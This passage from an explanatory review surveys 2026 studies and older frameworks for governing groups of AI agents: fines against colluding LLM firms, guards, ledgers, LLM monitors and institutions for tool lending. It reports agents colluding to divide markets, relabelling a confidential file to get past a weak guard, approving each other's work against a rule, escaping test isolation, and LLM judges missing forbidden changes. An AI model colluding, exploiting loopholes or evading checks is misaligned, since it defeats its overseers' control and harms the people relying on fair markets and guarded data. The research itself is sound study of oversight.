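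The threat of punishment alone did not stop firms from colluding. The Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines (an average of nearly five per run) and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs included at least one of these.

The study's main weakness is that its collusion score consists of concentration and specialisation, the same two measures the Oracle monitors. Firms changed their behaviour on these measures, but the study does not show that buyers were better off, because the published results include profits but not prices. Profits fell by 16 per cent under the governance graph, but the fines account for some of that.

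Dividing a market does not always raise prices. In the earlier experiment that the study replicates, Lin and colleagues found that each firm often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, with the other firm doing the reverse. The total of 85 units of each product gives a price of 100 − 85/2 = $57.50 under that experiment's demand. At the competitive benchmark, the firms make about 73 units of each product and the price is $63.33. Under the scoring rules, such a run would therefore count as severe collusion even though buyers paid less than they would under competition.

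It is also unclear what made the firms change. The notices advised them to diversify in every round, and no group of firms received the notices without the fines. The advice may explain much of the change. Following it could even have caused new problems for the firms, because the Oracle also treats nearly equal output as suspicious.

A market with only two firms is also a special case. Suspending one firm gives the other a monopoly, and with more firms it may be harder to tell who is coordinating with whom. The researchers were testing their own proposal, whose theory they set out in a companion paper, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues' *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety* (2026). They tried several versions of the rules and discarded those that did not reduce severe collusion. They then fixed the rules and collected new runs for the comparison, which is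 good practice, but the rules were still tuned to this market.

### A test by other researchers

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) adapted the governance graph to a different market and compared it with other mechanisms. Their 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, each produce one of three goods but benefit only from the other two, so they have to barter. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and give nothing in return. Over 200 rounds, Ng and Shen added up to 16 troublemakers.

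Mediation did best of the eight conditions, which also included reputation scores, binding contracts and the governance graph. Under mediation, a neutral program carries out the exchange, so that both sides deliver or neither does. This is regimentation, though agents choose whether to use it. Ng and Shen then had language models attack the mediated market and improved the attack six times. The best version of the attack reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3 per cent but did not stop trade.

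This suggests that graduated fines may be a poor choice where a program can complete both halves of an exchange at once. It is not a replication of the Cournot study, because cheating on a trade is easier to define and prevent than a gradual division of the market.

### When is a written rule enough?

Language models can respond to written rules, even though the written prohibition failed. In another simulated market, described in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simple instruction to avoid collusion brought prices down to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to the cost of production and below the competitive benchmark. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses earlier research in which small differences in the wording of a prompt substantially changed how far prices rose above the competitive level.

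*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) compares written rules with enforced ones outside a market. An agent at an organisation called Alpha has a confidential file and a task to complete. Sending the file to a specialist at another organisation, Beta, earns the agent 10 points without approval, which the rules forbid, and 9 points with approval. Keeping the task inside Alpha earns between 2 and 10 points, depending on the version of the task.

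Some conditions included a guard, a program that checks each action and can refuse it. One guard checked the file's current label, and the other checked the original permission and any later approval. The table shows the results for four models, with 384 runs per condition.

| Condition | Runs with a violation | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 (12.0%) | 86.5% |
| Short written rule | 27 (7.0%) | 90.9% |
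| Detailed written rule | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed written rule plus the original permission | 7 (1.8%) | 93.5% |
| Guard that checks the current label | 22 (5.7%) | 93.2% |
| Guard that checks the original permission | 0 | 95.6% |

The detailed rule stated that summarising, translating or relabelling a file does not remove its restrictions. Agents that read this rule never attempted a violation. Agents under the better guard attempted violations in 51 runs, but the guard blocked every attempt. In 44 of those runs, the agent then found a permitted way to finish the task.

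All 22 violations under the weaker guard occurred in tasks designed to exploit its flaw. The agent could relabel the file, and the guard would then read the new label and let the file go to Beta. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of the violations, although nobody had told it to look for a loophole.

Written rules probably worked better here than in the Cournot study because this rule was easier to follow. Sending a file to Beta is a single, recognisable action, and asking for approval loses only one point. In the Cournot market, no single decision is clearly a violation. Each firm makes one product more cheaply, so even fair competition involves some specialisation, and the prohibition does not define how much specialisation is too much. The same prompt also includes an instruction to maximise profit.

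Only one agent makes decisions in each run of the experiment, so the results reveal little about how agents behave together. The agents with the detailed rule also had different information from those under the weaker guard, so the comparison between instructions and enforcement is unfair. Zero violations in 384 runs are still compatible with a true violation rate of almost 1 per cent.

Abdullah X also showed that announcing a limit can change behaviour when enforcement stays the same. Four agents shared 100 units of computing power, and a program capped each request at 30. Among agents that needed less than 30 and were instructed to serve the common good, 2 of 256 requested exactly 30 when they did not know the cap, and 16 did so when they knew it. None did so when they were also instructed to request only what the task needed.

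### Do the guarantees survive a bad agent?

A written rule depends on the agent that reads it, whereas an enforced rule should hold even if the agent is confused or someone replaces it. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested this in a simulated mining settlement. Five agents draw water, dig ore and haul it. The settlement's software compares every attempted action with the true state of the simulated world and records accepted actions in a permanent ledger. It is supposed to provide five guarantees:

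- There is only one accepted history.
- Every invalid action meets with a refusal and a stated reason.
- The ledger alone is enough to reconstruct each agent's duties.
- The software never accepts the same piece of work twice.
- It never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

The researchers left the software alone and interfered with the agents.

| Change to the agents | What happened |
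|---|---|
| Removing the filter on what they remember | Stored beliefs rose from 817 to 44,021, and accepted actions per week fell from 16.7 to 5.7. |
| Shutting them down in the middle of a task and restarting them | They recovered their duties from the ledger and had an action accepted within 20 simulated minutes. |
| Replacing them with a language model | Accepted actions in a quiet week rose from 16–18 to 321–429. |
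| Having a trusted source tell them a falsehood | Each group of five made roughly 900 futile attempts to act on it in a week. |

All five guarantees held throughout, but the evidence for them is uneven. The software refused all 5,455 attempts to act on the falsehood, which was a serious test of its ability to refuse invalid actions. The language-model agents claimed 2,581 times to have completed a duty, but every claim was true, so the check for false claims never had one to reject.

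Marsden and colleagues argue that software designed to refuse invalid actions still needs testing, just as databases designed to stay consistent must be tested under load. This is a fair reply to the objection that the software only did what it was designed to do, but the load did not include an agent trying to get round the software. Real agents do try, as OpenAI's did when they got past the isolation in the test that METR investigated.

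The guarantees also did not make the agents useful. External control protected the settlement's records, but agents that believed the falsehood still wasted much of their week. Only the agents' own better judgement prevented this waste, as those that distrusted the source of the falsehood lost no time over it.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers kept the agents the same and changed the software. Saboteurs cut supports in the mine at night, and a tribunal later investigated the collapses. It examined the scene closely only if the danger had appeared suddenly. When warnings did not include the reading they had replaced, the tribunal could not recognise a sudden change, and it blamed an innocent cause or agent in 44 of 107 cases. Including the earlier reading reduced the number to 4. The tribunal reached as many verdicts either way, so an operator who only counted verdicts would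 have missed the problem.

### When the check itself is faulty

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested checks on more realistic work. The study used tau2-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to customers and changes records in a database. A typical violation is cancelling a flight booking that the airline's policy does not allow customers to cancel. Two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, handled 90 airline and retail tasks three times each under four conditions, for a total of 2,160 runs.

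Without any checks, agents made a forbidden change in 19.3 per cent of airline runs and 0.8 per cent of retail runs, or 11.1 per cent overall. The other conditions added safeguards one at a time. In the first, a language model assessed each proposed change, but the change went ahead even if it failed the assessment. The next condition also gave the agent up to two chances to correct a rejected proposal. The last also let the system block a change that still failed.

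Im found no statistically significant difference between the last condition and running the agent without checks. With GPT-4.1 mini on airline tasks, only the unchecked agent made a forbidden change in 11 pairs of runs, and only the checked agent did in 4. With GPT-4.1, there were 9 pairs of each kind. On retail tasks, GPT-4.1 seemed to do worse with the checks. Only the unchecked agent was right about whether to change the database in 17 pairs, and only the checked agent was in 4, but this difference was not significant after Im corrected for the number of comparisons.

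One reason, judging by the records of individual runs, may be that the checking model received at most the last 20 messages of the conversation and only the first 800 characters of each. In one retail run, a customer wanted to change an order, which was allowed because the order was still pending. The text showing this began at character 950 of a message, so the checker did not see it. The checker rejected the change five times for lack of evidence, and the system then blocked it.

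Im traced this fault in two runs but did not measure how much of the overall result it explains, or repair the checker and repeat the test. The study is therefore good evidence against this check but weak evidence against checking actions in general. Abdullah X's better guard succeeded with a complete record of permissions and a fixed rule for reading it.

The study also casts doubt on language models as monitors. Two people reviewed 120 of the runs and found 11 forbidden changes. A judge based on GPT-4.1 mini approved at least 10 of them, even when it was given the policy. The much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol approved 6 without the policy. With the policy it caught all 11, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 runs in which the agent did everything right. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred. But someone has to specify in advance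 which tasks call for a change, and the program cannot detect that an agent has changed the wrong thing.

### When agents have already learned to break the rule

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues enforced their rules from the first round. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested enforcement that begins after agents have settled into breaking a rule. Two agents check each other's programming work. They may accept it only after reading the complete log, but the channel between them is far too small to send the log. The rule therefore requires them to reject everything, but they usually earn more by accepting, and many pairs begin to accept each other's summaries instead.

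Cahyono saved 15 such pairs for each of three recent models and tried different remedies on copies of those pairs. The table shows how often both agents still broke the rule.

| Remedy | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Telling them that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| A penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
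| A penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Erasing both agents' memories | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty was 10 points, the same as the reward for a correct verdict, so an agent now earned nothing whether it accepted or rejected good work from the other agent. A larger penalty might have had more effect. Even so, the difference between the two penalties suggests that agents need to know what they are being punished for. It also strengthens the suspicion that the notices in the Cournot study caused some of the effect attributed to the fines.

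Removing one offender often failed to stop the practice while rewards continued. In 69 of 90 runs, the remaining agent resumed it with its new partner within five rounds, even though the newcomer used a different model. Suspending one robot in the warehouse would likewise achieve little if the others had learned the same habit.

Enlarging the channel was the most practical remedy, because it let the agents follow the rule and still do their work. They then read the logs and accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. "Collusion" is a harsh word for what they had done before, since the rule had made it impossible to approve even good work. Before increasing a penalty, a designer should check whether agents can comply and still do their task.

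### Which kinds of rule have measured support?

The evidence is strongest for rules that a program can check against a complete and reliable record before an action takes effect. Abdullah X's better guard and Marsden and colleagues' ledger stopped every prohibited action that agents attempted, and Ng and Shen's mediator withstood deliberate attacks. Whether a check works depends on the quality of the record, because similar checks failed when they relied on a label the agent could change or on half a message.

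The evidence for escalating fines is one large effect in one small market. The fines came with notices and advice, so nobody yet knows how well fines alone would work. The evidence for written rules is mixed, but they can work very well when they name a specific action and following them requires little sacrifice. Ye and Steinhardt's experiments showed that peer reporting needs protection against false accusations. The learned governor of Oesterle and colleagues has succeeded only in a card-matching game.

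None of these experiments included an owner like the newcomer, who could study the rules, pay a few fines and then send in a rewritten robot. The researchers chose the models and their instructions, and the agents had only a limited time to adapt. The experiments therefore did not test external control in the open systems it was meant for, where owners keep changing their agents in response to the rules.

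## Which approach suits which system, and which have been used in practice?

Someone who has to open a shared warehouse next month must choose controls based on what each one assumes about the agents and whether anyone has kept something similar running outside a laboratory. She cannot wait for experiments in which owners keep reprogramming their robots.

| | What it regulates | What it assumes about agents | Who applies it | How it changes | How it fails |
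|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Social law** | The actions open to every agent | Their builders program them to obey | Each agent's own code | The designer publishes a new law and builders rewrite their agents | An agent that gains by disobeying ignores it |
| **Policy** | Particular actions, such as leaving with a tool | They have to use equipment the operator controls | A program at that equipment | The operator edits the rule | Agents go round the checkpoint, or several permitted actions add up to harm |
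| **Electronic institution** | The order of steps in a shared activity | They know its message language and act only through it | Governors, which check every message | The designer issues a new specification, usually between sessions | It refuses harmless moves that nobody foresaw, and everything stops if the software does |
| **Organisation** | Who holds which role, and the duties of each role | They accept a role and can do its work | The organisation's software, or agents in supervisory roles | The operator redefines roles or reassigns them | A role stays empty, or its holder cannot do the work |
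| **Norm** | What agents ought to do, and what follows a breach | They or their owners care about the sanction | Monitors, and whoever carries out sanctions | Whoever has the authority amends it | Violations go unnoticed, or the sanction is too small |

A social law takes the least effort, and it is enough where every owner gains from following it. If some owners would gain by cheating, a policy can stop them, as long as the dangerous actions pass through a few points such as a door, a database or a payment service. An electronic institution takes more work to design and restricts agents more, so it is worthwhile mainly where the order of steps matters, as in an auction. Organisations suit long-running work in which agents come and go but the jobs stay the same. Norms can cover conduct that no program can check beforehand, provided that offenders have something to lose.

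One system often needs several of these approaches. In an online market, for example, an institution can ensure that bids arrive in order and winners pay, but its software cannot check whether a seller has described a used camera honestly. The market also needs a norm against misleading descriptions and someone to judge complaints.

### Where designers have put the rules

Yan and colleagues proposed a classification of such designs in 2025. It has three dimensions:

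- **Capabilities** are what a system can do about its rules while it runs. It may block violations, enforce the rules by monitoring and sanctions, or adapt the rules to new circumstances.
- **Place** is the part of the system that holds and applies the rules. This can be the organisation, the agents, their environment or the interaction between them. A radar camera that fines speeding drivers puts enforcement in the environment.
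- **Centralisation** depends on whether a single component holds the rules and a single component carries out each capability, or several components share the work.

A system can be centralised in one respect and not in another. Suppose each aisle of the warehouse has its own computer, and all the computers use the same rulebook. The rules are the same everywhere, but two computers may reach different decisions on the same case. If instead each aisle had its own rulebook and one central computer made every decision, the rulebooks might contradict one another.

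Yan and colleagues classified 11 frameworks. Eight, including EIDE, OperA and JaCaMo, place regulation in the organisation, and two place it in the agents. In one of these two, the Jason Normative Agent, each agent can detect violations, evaluate them and apply sanctions. The last framework, ANTE, places regulation in both. Its agents negotiate and can renegotiate contracts with one another, while a central component monitors the contracts and punishes breaches.

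Yan and colleagues found few agent-centred frameworks partly because of what they counted. Researchers have designed many agents that follow norms, but most have obedience built in, and the classification treats an agent's control of its own decisions as part of its autonomy, not as regulation. The low count therefore means that few frameworks let agents regulate one another. Yan and colleagues find this surprising, since such frameworks would be the basis for systems that regulate themselves.

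Seven of the eight organisation-centred frameworks can adapt their rules, but usually in a crude way. Some switch rules on and off under conditions the designer wrote in advance, and others have to restructure the whole organisation to change a rule.

The classification shows which designs exist, but it doesn't help in choosing the best one. Yan and colleagues say they have not yet evaluated each option's benefits and limitations. The preference for organisations may simply reflect the habits of a research community that has traditionally worked from the top down.

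### What has left the laboratory?

The largest documented deployment was Compranet, the Mexican federal government's online purchasing system, which had no agents in it. Noriega (2006) describes it in *Fencing the Open Fields*. The law required every federal ministry and publicly owned company, including the oil company PEMEX, to use it for purchases and building contracts. The government introduced it gradually from 1996, and it was fully working by about 2002.

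A purchase takes one to three months. The buying agency publishes a call, and interested suppliers pay for the detailed requirements. They can ask questions, and all participating suppliers see the answers. Compranet enforces the bidding deadline, keeps bids secret until the agency awards the contract, and then publishes only the winning bid. A supplier can appeal, which may force the agency to repeat the procedure. Once Compranet was running, officials rewrote the purchasing regulations to describe what the software did.

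Noriega counts Compranet as an electronic institution because he uses the term broadly, for software that upholds shared conventions among its participants. People operated it, although suppliers used software agents to find suitable calls for tender and auditors used them to look for misconduct. Its long use shows that buyers and sellers with conflicting interests can work under one central set of rules when the law gives them no alternative, but it isn't evidence that the same rules would still work with thousands of autonomous bidders, or that they reduced corruption.

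MASFIT, a system for Catalan fish auctions, was much closer to the research model. People in the auction halls of three ports continued to bid as before, while remote buyers could send software agents to bid in several ports at once. A governor controlled everything that passed between each agent and the auctions. In 2006 the system worked and users were testing it in an advanced trial, but it had not yet been deployed, and its commercial launch still depended on whether it suited the technology supplier's business model.

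MASFIT did not test buyers' agents for honesty or competence, but it strictly limited them to permitted moves at permitted times. Each buyer had to sign a contract and set up a credit line or similar guarantee. If a buyer failed to pay, the auction house still paid the seller and recovered the money from that guarantee. The company that supplied the market's technology also offered ready-made agents to buyers, so it had an interest in those customers' success while its software enforced the market's rules.

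*A Hotel Information System implementation using MAS technology* (Robles, Noriega and colleagues, 2006) describes an agent system operating in ten Latin American hotels with 2,040 rooms. Its agents passed information between staff, databases and business rules, following a script for each task. They only reacted to requests, and the program running the scripts could not control the messages they sent one another. The developers planned to replace that program with an electronic institution. *A Multi Agent Approach for the Representation and Execution of Medical Protocols* (2006), from the same group, applies an early version of the approach to outpatient care. These were real uses of agents, but the agents did not belong to rival owners, so these cases provide little evidence about controlling a robot like the newcomer's.

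Policies have spread most widely in a simple form, access control. *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (Johnson, 2026) mentions the database Milvus, which lets an operator grant access by user role, but only to a whole collection of data at a time. There is less evidence of practical use for the richer policy languages, and KAoS's military trial was only a demonstration.

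### Why the web has few such rules

Programmers cannot yet use norms and policies as ready-made components for agents on the web, the way they use links, pages and addresses to build a website. Kampik and colleagues trace this partly to a division between research communities. Researchers on multi-agent systems have detailed ideas about norms and organisations, but few industrial users. Industry does use the Web of Things, which connects physical devices through web standards, but it offers little support for norms. Its standards let a device describe its functions to a program, while advice on security and privacy is mostly written as guidelines for human developers. For example, an agent can find out how to open a medicine freezer without being able to read who is allowed to open it.

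Earlier standards also did badly. FIPA, a set of standards for communication between agents, has received little attention in recent years. P3P was meant to let websites state their privacy terms in a form a program could read and act on for its user. It failed, and its specification officially became obsolete in 2018.

Some of the obstacles are technical. Agents that reason about beliefs, desires and intentions may take an unpredictable amount of time to decide, and adding norms and privacy preferences gives them more to consider. Many methods for specifying conversations between agents also become restrictive when three or more parties take part.

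Kampik and colleagues propose separating policies, preferences and norms, which designers often mix together. Policies control devices and services, preferences guide individual agents, and norms apply to members of an organisation. In their vaccination example, a policy determines who can take doses out of the freezer, a patient's agent has preferences about sharing medical data, and the vaccination centre has a norm that the most vulnerable people come first. Near closing time, a doctor may have to choose between breaking that norm and letting a thawed dose expire. The freezer's policy should let the doctor make that choice, since the centre can ask for an explanation afterwards.

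There appear to be two ways to bring policies, institutions and norms into ordinary software. Developers could adopt a complete agent framework, which offers the most features but requires them to learn an unfamiliar style of programming. Or researchers could package single features, such as roles, as modules for common programming languages. Modules are quick to install and seem more likely to spread, but they would leave out much of what makes a rule effective, such as someone with the authority to impose sanctions.

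Charpenay, Baldoni and colleagues (2023), in *Governing Agents on the Web*, ask where that authority could come from in the web's own structure. Their example is Carrel, a design for allocating donated organs among Spanish hospitals. They give it the rule that a hospital's agent may not accept an organ after receiving the offer of a better match. An institution could apply this rule in several ways:

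- It could publish the rule on a page that agents read. It can then change the rule at any time, but the page cannot stop anyone from breaking it.
- It could run a server that agents also write to, which can keep a record of what they have done.
- It could run a proxy, a program that relays the agents' messages. The institution can then change the rule, remember past behaviour and impose sanctions.

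If agents contact one another directly, the structure of the web does not guarantee records or sanctions. An institution on the web therefore has to stand between the agents, as a governor does, or control something they need. In Carrel, for example, agents could need a certificate to confirm an offer, and the institution could withdraw the certificate from a hospital that broke the rule.

### What software for language-model agents provides

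Developers of language-model agents are now building many of the same parts. Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) write in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* that platforms for coding agents already supply tools with defined inputs, project rules and review steps. But these platforms serve individual developers, so whoever deploys the agents still has to establish whose authority they act on and keep records that an auditor can use.

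In a bank, one analyst's agent may read confidential evidence or start an action that binds the whole company. Fatouros and colleagues therefore propose attaching a "Security Context" to every task. It records who started the task, in what role, which data and tools the agent may use, and when the permission expires. The system checks for this context before each search, tool call or report, and refuses to proceed if it is missing. An agent that delegates part of the task can narrow the permissions it passes on but never broaden them. A log that nobody can edit records every refusal and its reason.

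In one example, an agent examines an email that asks for a transfer of €184,000. It concludes that someone is probably impersonating a client, gives its confidence as 0.71, links to its evidence and recommends holding the payment. A person then reviews the recommendation. The agent also reads a file describing the bank's rules and procedures, but this file cannot grant permissions, so an attacker who altered it could not give the agent access to more data. An attacker could still mislead the agent with a false document that it is allowed to read.

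The proposal includes close counterparts of the older frameworks' roles, permissions and governors. It has a plan for testing but no results from production. It assumes that one organisation has authority over the agents and their users. The warehouse designer has no such authority over the newcomer's company, so she would need to add sanctions that apply to an outside owner and a way for that owner to appeal.

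Agents from different organisations also need information about one another's rules. Johnson describes a format in which agents declare how they handle data, for example whether they use it for marketing or to train models. Developers have discussed adding these declarations to the "Agent Cards" that agents use to describe themselves in A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, but this is still a proposal. In a test with artificial data, a knowledge base without policy checks sent agents 158 notifications, of which 78 broke a data policy. With the checks, it sent only the 80 permitted ones. This result is expected when a filter applies exact rules to accurate declarations. Johnson acknowledges that the method depends on truthful declarations, and a marketing company's agent could falsely declare that it does scientific research.

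Ghoroghi overstates the case in complaining that recent work on AI agents is rebuilding older theory with little knowledge of it, since Johnson, for one, draws on electronic institutions and Ostrom's principles. But Ghoroghi is right that the older theory includes results that would be hard to rediscover, particularly about what no set of rules can achieve. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved one such result, about trade between two parties who each know only their own valuation.

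Suppose one robot wants to buy another's turn with a wrench, and neither owner knows whether the buyer values the turn more than the seller does. In general, no trading rule can ensure that the sale happens whenever it would benefit both, that neither owner expects to lose by taking part, and that nobody else has to subsidise the trade. A designer who knows this theorem can decide at the start which of these three conditions to give up, rather than risk spending months looking for a protocol that cannot exist.

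### A combination for the warehouse

MASFIT is the best model for lending tools, because it also had to admit strangers' agents without trusting them. The newcomer would sign a contract making his company responsible for its robot, and pay a deposit before the robot could borrow anything. The designer would not inspect the robot's program, because she would have to do so again after every update, and the contract and deposit protect her whatever the program does.

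A social law is enough to keep robots out of one another's way in the aisles, because no owner gains by breaking it. Keeping people safe also requires barriers with sensors.

The tools belong in a locked cabinet run by a small electronic institution, which opens a loan when the storekeeper issues a wrench and closes it when the storekeeper confirms that the wrench is back. A policy on the cabinet door could control whether a robot may take a wrench, but it would not connect that loan with a later return.

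Software cannot physically take a wrench back from a robot, so prompt return has to be a norm, backed by the deposit and by suspension for repeated lateness. A person should hear appeals, and no robot should be suspended only because other robots have reported it.

A policy at the exit gate would keep tagged tools inside, with exceptions for repair robots and emergencies. It would also allow a smaller deposit. About €105 is enough while the newcomer can use the wrench only inside the warehouse, where keeping it is worth €100 to him. If his robot could leave with the wrench and he could sell it for €300, the deposit would have to be about €316 (300 ÷ 0.95, if the storekeeper still overlooks 5 per cent of returns). Honest owners would have to pay the larger deposit too.

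Some rules should be harder to change than others. Ghoroghi treats how hard each rule is to amend as a design choice. Owners could change the loan limit by an ordinary vote, but not the rule that protects people in the aisles.

If the designer cannot afford everything at once, she should install the aisle barriers first, because a deposit cannot undo an injury. The cabinet, contract and deposit should come next, since they deal with the newcomer's reason for keeping tools. The gate can wait if owners are willing to pay the larger deposit in the meantime.
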